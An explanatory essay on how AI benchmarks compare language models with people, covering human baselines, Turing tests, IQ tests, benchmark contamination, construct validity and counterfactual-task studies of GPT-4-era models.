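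The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez doesn't dispute their main finding, that GPT-4 passed, and he agrees that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to overturn it. But the evidence against the "top 10%" claim is strong, because it depends mostly on who sits the exam in February and hardly at all on his statistical assumptions.

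### How benchmark designers measure people

Law graduates are at least a large group, and they need to pass the bar exam to get a licence. Most AI benchmarks have no such group, and their designers pay a small number of people to answer some of the questions.

Declerck and colleagues examined the comparison with human scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten tests of understanding English. By 2023, the best systems had beaten the human baseline on six of the ten. These systems had been trained specifically for the tests, and most were older than GPT-4. On nearly every test, people had answered only a sample of the questions, while the systems answered them all. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the sample was 100 questions, or 3% of the total. The people scored 89% and the best of the top five systems scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the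 human score is about six points either way, so the system's lead could easily be due to chance.

Low pay may have reduced some of the human scores. On one reading test, people earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On another, four people got 18.2% of the questions wrong even though each question had only two possible answers, and nobody has reported what they were paid. The answer keys also contain mistakes. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key lists "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. A careful reader would lose a point on this question, but a system trained on thousands of similar questions might gain it by having learned the habits of the people who wrote the key.

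Other choices made the human scores higher. *SuperGLUE* (2019) describes a training phase for the six tests on which the benchmark's designers recruited people themselves. Workers read instructions and practised on up to 30 examples, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker went on to the real questions. The designers then took the majority answer of five workers. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. A baseline made this way reflects the combined answers of several people who have practised and are good at the task, which is a much higher standard than one average person.

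A comparison is especially unfair if only one side gets to practice. On COPA, a SuperGLUE test that asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects, ChatGPT scored 58% without being shown any examples, while the human baseline, from people who had been through a training phase, was 100%. The gap is so large that practice probably doesn't explain all of it, but we can't tell from these scores whether ChatGPT lacked the ability or misunderstood the task. The study of GPT-4's planning was fairer in this respect, because the 50 people who stacked blocks got the same rules and worked example as the model.

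Readers can allow for such differences only if researchers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers state how many people took the test, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three AI developers with this standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details were in none of the reports.

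In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a general comparison group for AI systems: a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. These adults would get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI system. The results would show what percentage of the sample the system beats in each of ten areas, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues treat a score above the median in all ten as evidence that the system can match at least half of the people in the sample.

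This would give the vague term "human level" a definite meaning, but it would refer to educated adults in general. Fewer than 1% of American adults are lawyers, so a system could be at the 99th percentile of such a sample on legal questions and still do worse than every lawyer in it. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability, and they recommend further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in everything.

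Tools also complicate the comparison. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, which is awkward. They compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because she got a calculator.

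### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that includes its own human baseline. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and then decides which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell the two apart.

Researchers have often used a simpler version, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person. Jones and Bergen ran a public online experiment of this kind for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports their controlled version with five-minute conversations, in which interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. The 2024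 title is based on 54% being close to guessing, but GPT-4 fell short by 13 percentage points if the standard is how often real people pass.

Turing's original design removes this ambiguity because each verdict is a choice between a model and a person. Interrogators who can't tell them apart will choose the model half the time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 such games with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, over the person in 73% of games.

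GPT-4.5 got that result while playing a character. Its prompt told it to be an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, usually replies in fewer than five words and doesn't try very hard to seem human. When it had a plainer prompt with the rules, recent news and the goal of passing as human, interrogators chose it in only 36% of games. Meta's Llama 3.1 fell from 56% to 38% without the character. GPT-4o, the only GPT-4-era OpenAI model in the experiment, got 21%, but the researchers tried it only with the plainer prompt, so its score should be compared with GPT-4.5's 36%, not 73%.

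Jones and Bergen see little difference between a model that passes because of a prompt and one that passes unaided, since further training could build the same behaviour into the model. That seems right about what the technology can do, but it is less clear that the contest was even. Jones and Bergen chose the character and the models after trying five prompts and seven models on other players, while the human witnesses were ordinary, uncoached participants. The 73% therefore comes from comparing a carefully prepared model with unprepared people.

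The verdict also depended on the judges. With the character prompt, Llama beat the real person in 65% of games on Prolific but only 45% among undergraduates, who could ask each other about things like lunch spots on campus. GPT-4.5 with the plainer prompt won 42% on Prolific and 28% among the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen count the 42% as indistinguishable from people, but 76 games are too few to rule out a real disadvantage. With the character prompt, GPT-4.5 won most of its games in both groups, so that result is much more robust.

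To check that the interrogators were paying attention, the researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple, fixed rules. It won 23% of its games, so interrogators could usually recognise a machine. But they had only five minutes, and most of them made small talk. Interrogators who made strange remarks or used known tricks for making language models misbehave were the most accurate. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer games, expert interrogators or rewards for correct answers might make the test harder. Their experiment shows that GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a short chat with a layperson. They describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a system seems, which is different from how intelligent it is.

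### An IQ test for ChatGPT

In March 2023 Eka Roivainen, a psychologist at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, gave ChatGPT the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used IQ test. He described the result in a Scientific American article, *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*. ChatGPT's estimated verbal IQ was 155, higher than 99.9% of the 2,450 people whose results set the scale.

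The comparison group matters much less here than it did for the bar exam. College-educated Americans in the sample had an average verbal IQ of 113, and only 5% of them scored 132 or more, so a score of 155 is exceptional among them too. The difficulty is what the test measures when the subject is not a person.

Roivainen could use only five of the eleven parts. ChatGPT couldn't take the five nonverbal parts because it had no eyes, ears or hands. He also left out the part in which people repeat a list of digits from memory, reasoning that ChatGPT lacks human short-term memory. ChatGPT could have repeated the digits because they would still have been in the text it was processing, but that would be like letting a person read them from a card.

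Psychologists can reasonably estimate a person's score on a whole test from their verbal score, because the two are closely linked. The evidence for that link comes entirely from people. Roivainen relied on it when he wrote that ChatGPT appeared to be very intelligent by human standards. Yet ChatGPT failed an easy riddle. When asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, it answered that it didn't have enough context to know which Sebastian was meant.

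The scoring rules rest on a similar assumption. When the vocabulary part asks what a gadget is, an example such as a phone earns one point and a fuller definition earns two. In a person, a detailed answer is a sign of a good grasp of the word. ChatGPT's answers to nearly everything were so long that Roivainen began using the button that cut them off. He had once taken the test himself and scored lower than ChatGPT, and he thought this was mainly because his answers were so brief.

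Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that human tests also rest on the unstated assumption that the person taking them has not memorised thousands of books or large parts of the internet. A question about the capital of Ukraine is useful in an IQ test because people who know many such facts have usually been curious and learned well from limited experience. GPT-4-era systems learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the same correct answer is weak evidence of how efficiently they learn.

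### Measuring intelligence without people

Some critics conclude that researchers should replace human tests with tests designed for AI. A 2023 forum post went further and argued that human tests greatly underestimate models like GPT-4, and that GPT-4 was arguably already well past human intelligence on an objective scale.

Language models learn by predicting each next word in a text. After "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", people care whether the next word is "Kenya", and they write tests about facts like that. Training gives such words no special weight, so the model has to learn to predict "rainy" after "It was a" just as much as "Kenya". According to the post, GPT-2, a 2019 model, was already better than people at predicting the next word overall, and GPT-4 came to rival them even on the small part of the task that they care about and practise most. The post compares this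 to a science-fiction author who sets out only to write better stories and ends up rivalling the top scientists in every field. On this view, human tests miss most of what the model can do.

The claim about prediction is largely correct. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each next token in passages from the web. The people were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Seven of the people spent about five hours making more than 500 guesses each, and they did no better than the rest.

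Perplexity is the usual measure of how good a model's probabilities are, which a single guess doesn't test. Better predictors have lower perplexity. A perplexity of 12 means the predictor is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Nobody can write down probabilities for some 50,000 tokens, so the researchers showed people two candidates at a time, asked how likely each was to be the right one, and estimated perplexity from the answers. The method assumes everyone has the same probabilities in mind, and the researchers used only 120 passages. People again did worse than small language models.

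Some of the gap arose because people aren't used to predicting fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of the reduction came from whole words being more natural for people and how much from the filter removing rare names that models predict well.

The inference from skill at prediction to intelligence is much weaker. In the guessing game, every participant lost to GPT-Neo-125M, a model less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3 that can't hold a sensible conversation. If skill at predicting web text measured intelligence, this model would be more intelligent than all of them, which hardly anyone would accept. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can beat people at prediction and still be poor at planning, and that it may win partly by storing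 more general knowledge. A reply to the essay *GPTs are predictors not imitators* points out that brains also predict, but they predict what a person is about to see, hear and feel. A contest on web text therefore tests people on a kind of prediction they have hardly practised.

A defender of the post could answer that GPT-4, unlike the tiny model, also does well on exams, and that it gained nearly all of its exam ability by learning to predict text. That is a fair point about how much a model can learn from prediction, but it relies on human exams as evidence of GPT-4's intelligence, and those are the tests the post was meant to replace. A commenter objected that a mind so far beyond ours should have produced recognisable works of genius. The reply was that people might not recognise genius in areas they don't understand or care about. This could be true, but then no observation could count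 against the claim.

An objective scale would need a fixed set of tasks and a rule for weighting them. Next-token prediction seems to provide both, but the result depends on the text, which people wrote mostly about things that matter to them, and on how engineers divide it into tokens. One suggestion in the discussion under the post was to measure how efficiently a system narrows down a weighted space of possibilities. Somebody would still have to choose the weights, and a different choice could put people ahead. The claim about GPT-4 also needs a way to measure generality, and the post's author admitted to having no principled one.

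*Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* takes the opposite view. The essay calls extensive human data the main tool for checking that a test measures intelligence, and the only one for interpreting its scores. It argues that a test which measured intelligence in people accurately, completely and exclusively would also work for models. The Wechsler test does not meet that standard, as ChatGPT's score suggests, and probably no existing test does. But the essay is right that a scale needs human data before anyone can place people on it. Perplexity can rank two models without human participants, but to find out whether either is better than people, Shlegeris and colleagues had to pay people to play the same game.

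## Does a high score show the ability a test is named after?

Even when the comparison with people is fair, a score shows only how many items a model got right, while the test's name usually suggests a broader ability. Researchers use GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems on which GPT-4 scored 92%, to measure mathematical reasoning, and sometimes reasoning in general. Whether the score supports such claims depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability (the construct) that its designers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that nobody can measure a construct directly, as they can a person's height.

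### How designers justify their benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how the designers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 specialists answered a fixed list of questions about each one. The review treats a benchmark as a chain of phenomenon, task and metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is how often the model's final answer exactly matches the key.

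Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78%) defined the phenomenon they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their items from datasets that were easy to get. Only 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

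These percentages are rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A paper that gives no evidence of validity may also describe a good test. Still, the review shows that readers often have to work out for themselves what a score means.

The choice of questions can make a score misleading even if nobody has cheated. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American maths contest that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show how well a model would do on the same kinds of problems with larger numbers, where language models have more trouble.

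Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, although they think contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more doubtful about extending the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". That seems right, because the same 92% can be good evidence of skill at grade-school maths but weak evidence of logical reasoning in general.

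One standard check is to compare scores on different tests. If several maths benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the others. Psychologists call this convergent validity. The scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. This check is less useful for language models than for people, because training text that contains the answers to one maths benchmark may well contain the answers to others. Scores on those benchmarks would then rise together whether or not the model could reason.

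### Three explanations of a pass

A model may pass a test because it has the ability the test is named after. It may also pass because it memorised the items, or close copies of them, during training, or because it relies on a shortcut, a pattern that produces right answers on this test but not elsewhere.

In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a clear case of a shortcut. In 2018, researchers reported that a neural network could tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs with high accuracy. Photographs of malignant lesions were more likely to include a ruler, and the network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included one. A search for test images copied into the training data would not have revealed the problem, because the network could also use the ruler in new photographs.

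Invented numbers can illustrate how much we can learn from a pass. Suppose that a model with the ability passes a test with probability 0.9, and a model that has memorised the items passes with probability 0.8. Suppose also that on a newly written version of the test, these probabilities are 0.85 and 0.2.

| Result (invented numbers) | If the model has the ability | If it memorised the items | What the result favours |
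|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the original test | 0.9 | 0.8 | ability, by 1.1 to 1 |
| Passes the fresh version | 0.85 | 0.2 | ability, by 4.25 to 1 |
| Fails the fresh version | 0.15 | 0.8 | memorisation, by 5.3 to 1 |

Someone who began undecided between the two explanations should raise the probability of ability from 50% to only 53% after a pass on the original test, but to 81% after a pass on the fresh version. A sceptic who began at 10 to 1 against ability would reach only 30% after a pass on the fresh version. Two people can therefore agree on how strongly a result supports ability and still disagree about whether the model has it.

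A fresh version of the test helps only if the suspected memorisation or shortcut no longer raises the score. New photographs would reveal that a network had memorised the old ones, but not that it looks for rulers. The new items also must not be harder for unrelated reasons, because then a model with the ability would fail too. Most arguments about the experiments below concern one of these two conditions. The example is also simplified, since a real model can have some of the ability and rely on memory and shortcuts for the rest.

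### New problems of the same kind

The simplest fresh version of a test is a set of problems published after the model's training data ended. According to Mitchell, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before its 2021 cutoff and much worse on later ones. She calls this a strong indication that the earlier problems were in the training data. She is probably right, since programming problems often circulate online with their solutions. But GPT-4 could also have done worse because the later problems were harder, so we would need to check that human programmers found the two sets equally difficult.

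Contamination also affected tests of models after GPT-4. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source Python software, and leading systems had scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it, as Landgrebe and Smith (2026) recount in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. OpenAI had found in an audit that models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. It also examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct programs.

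Landgrebe and Smith believe that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and they use the audit to argue that rising scores are not evidence against this view. The memorised solutions support their case, but the faulty tests mostly weaken it, because a test that rejects correct programs makes a model look worse than it is. They also mention SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code that models should not have seen. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, compared with more than 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. As they acknowledge, its tasks are also deliberately longer and harder, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to contamination.

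They cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is reliable in all circumstances. They infer that contamination can rarely be ruled out, so a score is weaker evidence of capability. With the invented numbers, this leaves a reader near 1.1 to 1. A score that memory could explain is poor evidence of ability, but it is not evidence that the ability is missing.

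### Maths problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) made new versions of GSM8K in a more controlled way. They turned 100 of its test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 problems each. Each problem required the same reasoning steps on every test. The researchers gave the tests to 25 models.

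The models' scores varied from one test paper to another. The best and worst results of Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, were more than 12 percentage points apart, and those of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini were about 15 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning, but occasional slips could produce it too. If a model got each problem right with probability 0.8, whatever the names and numbers, its score on a paper of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best and worst scores on 50 papers would typically be about 18 points apart. The observed gaps show that these models were not fully reliable on problems of this kind, but they don't show that particular numbers caused the errors.

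The comparison with the original problems is more informative. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 problems was on the high side of the range of scores on the new test papers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original problems were in the training data. This is plausible, but the 21 results are not independent, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those problems happened to have slightly easier numbers, nearly every model would have done better on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing numbers from ranges close to the original ones.

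GPT-4o's score barely fell, so its high score on GSM8K didn't depend on having memorised the answers to those problems. It also passed the kind of fresh test where, as in the invented example, a pass counts as real evidence of ability.

Changing the numbers doesn't expose every shortcut. Word problems in textbooks and training data rarely contain facts the solver doesn't need, so a model might do well by turning each statement into a step of the calculation. To test for this, the Apple team added a detail that seems relevant but isn't. In Mitchell's example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. A solver who assumes that every number must be used will subtract the five and get 185.

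Mirzadeh and colleagues report that accuracy on such problems fell substantially for all the leading models, by up to 65%. The models still struggled when the prompt contained several worked examples with similar irrelevant details. The study included the reasoning model o1-preview, so the difficulty was not confined to GPT-4-era systems.

The team hypothesizes that language models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and imitate the steps they saw in training. The results support a weaker claim. The 65% fall was the largest for any model, and a model that sometimes subtracts the small kiwis and sometimes doesn't is not following a single rule blindly. A schoolchild used to problems in which every number matters might make the same mistake, and we would not usually conclude that she can't reason. We might reasonably conclude that her marks had overstated how carefully she reads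 the question, and this seems a fair reading of the models' scores too.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models could do and changed an assumption in each that people usually leave unstated. They call the new versions counterfactual tasks. For example, we normally add in base 10, where we carry when a column reaches ten. In base 9 we carry when it reaches nine, so 27 + 62 = 100. Someone who understands carrying can add in either base, unlike someone who has only memorized base-10 sums.

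The table gives some of GPT-4's results when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 98% in base 10 | 74% in base 16, 39% in base 9 |
| Working out what a program does | 74% | 25% when list positions are numbered from 1, not 0 |
| Drawing logical conclusions | 99% | 83% when the premises contradict common sense |
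| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | 88% | 54% when knights and bishops swap places |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | 100% | 61% when one rule is different |
| Writing code that draws an object | 86% | 51% when the object must be upside down |

One of the objects was a unicorn, as in Bubeck's test. GPT-4 could draw a recognisable one the right way up, but it struggled to produce anything meaningful when asked for one upside down or on its side. This makes the original drawing weaker evidence that GPT-4 had a flexible concept of a unicorn.

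Misunderstanding the new rules explains little of the drop in GPT-4's scores. Wu and colleagues checked this with easier questions. When they asked which number comes next in base 9, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time, and it always correctly said where the knights and bishops started.

Under the changed rules, GPT-4 still did better than chance on most tasks, although its 54% on chess was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the same model can both reason and recite, and that a high score on the usual version of a task is not enough to show a fully general ability.

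In base 10, GPT-4 got 98% of two-digit sums and 83% of four-digit sums right. In base 9, its accuracy fell from 39% to 15%. Wu and colleagues see the slower fall in base 10 as a sign of memorisation. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for GPT-4 to have stored most of the answers one by one, so it must have learned some kind of procedure. It had apparently not learned to separate that procedure from base 10, in which it had nearly always seen it used.

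Worked examples closed much of the gap. With 16 in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from 39% to 88% in base 9, from 57% to 87% in base 11, and from 60% to almost 100% in base 8. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained in three of the four unusual bases and that extra examples helped less and less. The improvement seems at least as important, since 16 examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of other sums. Either GPT-4 had a procedure it could transfer to other bases with some help, or it learned one very quickly.

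One objection is that people do worse under unfamiliar rules too. Most adults would make mistakes adding in base 9 without practice. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suggest that people might do worse under time pressure and could succeed given time to think and correct themselves. This is plausible for addition and chess, but without human scores on the same items, we can't tell how much of the fall from 98% to 39% is peculiar to GPT-4. The altered tasks may also be harder than the originals. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and musicians often find a note in an unfamiliar key by recalling it in the familiar one and then transposing it, which adds a step.

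### The dispute over analogies

In one long dispute, people did take the altered test. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve many kinds of analogy problem without any examples, often as well as people. They called this an emergent ability, meaning one that had appeared without training for it. Some of their problems used strings of letters. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet.

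Two pairs of critics replied, Damian Hodel and Jevin West in 2023 and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell in 2024. They suspected that the models relied on similar material in their training data, and tested this by shuffling the alphabet. Hodel and West's version begins x y l k w b f, and later contains the run r q a h v. In this alphabet, if x y l k becomes x y l w, then r q a h should become r q a v. The rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but a model is very unlikely to have learned the new order from its training text. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse with shuffled alphabets than with the normal one. Both pairs concluded that the models' success depended on how closely a problem resembled the training data.

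Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) responded in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that they had invented many of the original problems themselves so that models could not have seen them. GPT-3 had beaten people on one set, the Digit Matrices, which used grids of digits in unusual orders, and the critics' experiments did not explain that result.

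The second point was that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To find the next letter, a model has to count through an unfamiliar list to locate each letter's position, and language models are known to count badly. Webb and colleagues therefore used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. Without being told to, it often wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions, but it worked out the analogies themselves without code.

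One study compared GPT-4 with 99 people on problems in which letters moved one place, and with another 97 people on problems in which they moved two. People clearly outperformed GPT-4 when it couldn't use code. When it could, it did about as well as people, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. People also found the two-place problems harder, so their accuracy depended on such details too. GPT-4's mistakes also looked reasonable, since 46% of them followed a simpler but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

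This is a good answer to the claim that GPT-4 could solve only analogies that resembled its training data. It is less convincing as proof that counting was the whole problem, because the version of GPT-4 without code was prompted to give only the answer, while the version with code was free to reason at length first, and usually did. Some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning and not from the code. Testing GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning but no code would separate the two.

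Webb and colleagues concede that a person would not solve these problems by running a program, and the people in their experiment found the next letter without one. GPT-4 was capable of analogical reasoning in an unfamiliar alphabet if the term means seeing which relation connects two strings and applying it to a third, but it fell short if the term also requires doing this unaided wherever a person could. The two sides disagreed more about which of these abilities the test was meant to measure than about what GPT-4 did.

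### Common and rare ciphers

When an unfamiliar task is also harder, a lower score is difficult to interpret. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for pairs of tasks that differ in how often they appear online but hardly at all in difficulty. They reasoned that a system trained by autoregression, which means predicting the next word from the words before it, should do better when the task is common in its training text and when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if neither should matter.

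Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "How" into "Ipx". People often use a shift of 13 online to hide puzzle hints and plot twists, and a shift of 3 is well known because Julius Caesar used it. Most other shifts are rare. The researchers told GPT-4 which shift they had used, showed it an example, and asked it to decode 100 ordinary sentences for each shift from 1 to 25.

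GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded fewer than 3% with each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2. A person who can count back one place or three can count back two, so it is hard to explain these results by saying that people also do worse on unfamiliar material.

The same pattern appeared in other pairs of tasks:

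- GPT-4 formed 76% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words, and 3% from the second letters.
- It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order, and 32% into reverse alphabetical order. With numbers, where both orders are common, it got 82% and 80%.
- It got 33% right when it had to multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and none right when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

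The probability of the answer mattered as well. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but 13% when it was a jumble of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. For a given coded message, the probability of each possible answer is proportional to

P(message | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor is the probability of the coded message if a given answer is right. The second is how likely that answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the coded message. For a cipher, the first factor should be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, so the second shouldn't matter. But a neural network's estimates are rarely that exact, so several answers keep some probability and the second factor favors the more natural sentence. This would explain why GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent. It decoded one message as "Well, if there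 isn't cake, to be it", when the right answer was "Well, if they don't come, so be it".

McCoy and colleagues claim that one task was harder for GPT-4 than another when it should not have been. They don't claim that the model was unable to do the rare tasks, since they used simple prompts and acknowledge that step-by-step prompting can raise accuracy considerably. But the difference in difficulty is enough to make a score misleading. A test with only the 13-place cipher would have suggested that GPT-4 could decode shift ciphers about half the time, which would have been wrong for nearly every other shift.

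The same researchers repeated several of the tests on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Most of the difference between common and rare tasks had disappeared. o1-preview formed 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter ones correctly, and it was about equally accurate on the common and rare ciphers when the answers were ordinary sentences. When the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with *i*, it again did better on the common versions. It also did far more intermediate work on the rare cipher and the rare acronyms, despite nearly equal accuracy.

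The advantage for likely answers was more persistent. On the cipher task, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. These 2024 results show that training for reasoning can remove one weakness while leaving another partly in place. McCoy and colleagues suggest that giving models a component that doesn't rely on probabilities might help, such as one that runs Python code, which can shift letters just as accurately when the message makes no sense.

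## Does failing an easy task show that an ability is missing?

A test score can understate what a model can do as well as overstate it. GPT-4 was bad at adding in base 9 until its prompt included worked examples, so a tester who stopped at the first score might have concluded that it couldn't do such sums. Psychologists have long had the same problem with infants and animals, who often fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it's meant to measure.

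### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what people know about their language, from performance, what they do with that knowledge on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines.

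Infants seem to know something about gravity, even though they drop their favourite toys as if they didn't. When psychologists showed them an object floating in mid-air, they stared at it longer than at one resting on a surface, as if it surprised them. They apparently drop their toys because of poor motor control.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to talk, but this might only be because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. So researchers had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This is much better evidence that he lacked the capacity for language than a failure to speak would have been.

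Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, with examples from image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a neural network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers designed changes that still worked after passing through a model of the human retina, people who saw the pictures briefly also took the cat for a dog.
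- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". They have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance.
- Adapt the task to each. One study found that people's accuracy drops suddenly when a picture is cropped below a critical size, while a network's declines gradually. The researchers had used fragments chosen for people. With fragments chosen for the network, its accuracy also dropped suddenly.

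### Counting letters

Many GPT-4-era systems gave the number of r's in "strawberry" as two. The word has three, and a child who can spell it can count them.

A language model receives text as numbers, not letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with a number. It might cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model gets three numbers. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. The model can know this only if it has learned how the token is spelled, for example from training text that spells words out. A person who had only heard the word would have a similar problem.

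Tokens may not be the whole explanation, because language models are also bad at counting, as the dispute over analogies showed. A tester can separate the two causes by typing the word with spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If the model then counts correctly, tokens probably caused the mistake. If it still gets the number wrong, it has trouble counting.

Neither explanation helps a user who wants to know whether a word fits a crossword. She can't change the tokenizer, and a wrong answer may be worded as confidently as a right one. The failure is good evidence that the system is unreliable at counting letters in ordinary use, but weak evidence about its ability to reason.

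### Easier and harder tests of the same knowledge

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much a test's format affects language models' scores. An auxiliary task demand is a difficulty in a test that is separate from the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, putting a sum into a story adds a demand on reading to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic harder.

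Researchers tested 13 openly available models in an easier and a harder format. The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). One question says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, then asks for the price of the coat. The correct answer is $1.50, but $3 is tempting. In the harder format, the model had to write the answer. In the easier one, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the correct and tempting answers.

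For example, suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and the tempting one 0.06, and spreads the rest over hundreds of other continuations. With these probabilities, the model would pass a test that compares the two answers' probabilities, but would write the correct answer only one time in ten.

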